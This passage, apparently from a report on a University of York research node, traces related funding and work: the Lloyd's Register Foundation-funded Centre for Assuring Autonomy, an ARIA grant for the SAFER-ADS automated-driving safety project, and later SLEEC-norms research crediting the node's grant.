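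York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy works on a subject closely related to the node's, but the partnership behind it is three years older than the node, and Lloyd's Register Foundation funds it with a £13.9 million grant. The link between the centre and the node is Calinescu, who belonged to the centre's forerunner, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, while he led the node, according to the University of York.

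Calinescu has since won other funding. *ARIA TA3*, an entry in the online database Longterm Wiki, records a £460,000 grant to York in September 2024 from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a UK government funder of ambitious research. The database relies on automated checks. The grant funds SAFER-ADS, a project on the safety of advanced AI in automated driving, which the database still listed as active in May 2026. Its five leaders include Calinescu and Stefanakos of the DAISY team. The entry does not connect the grant to the node, so it is evidence only that researchers moved on to related work with new funding.

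The evidence of continuity is firmer for the research on SLEEC norms. The 2026 paper on the home-care robot's rules credits the node's grant, so the researchers traced part of that work back to the node. This does not mean that the grant was still running in 2026, because academic papers often appear years after their funding ends.
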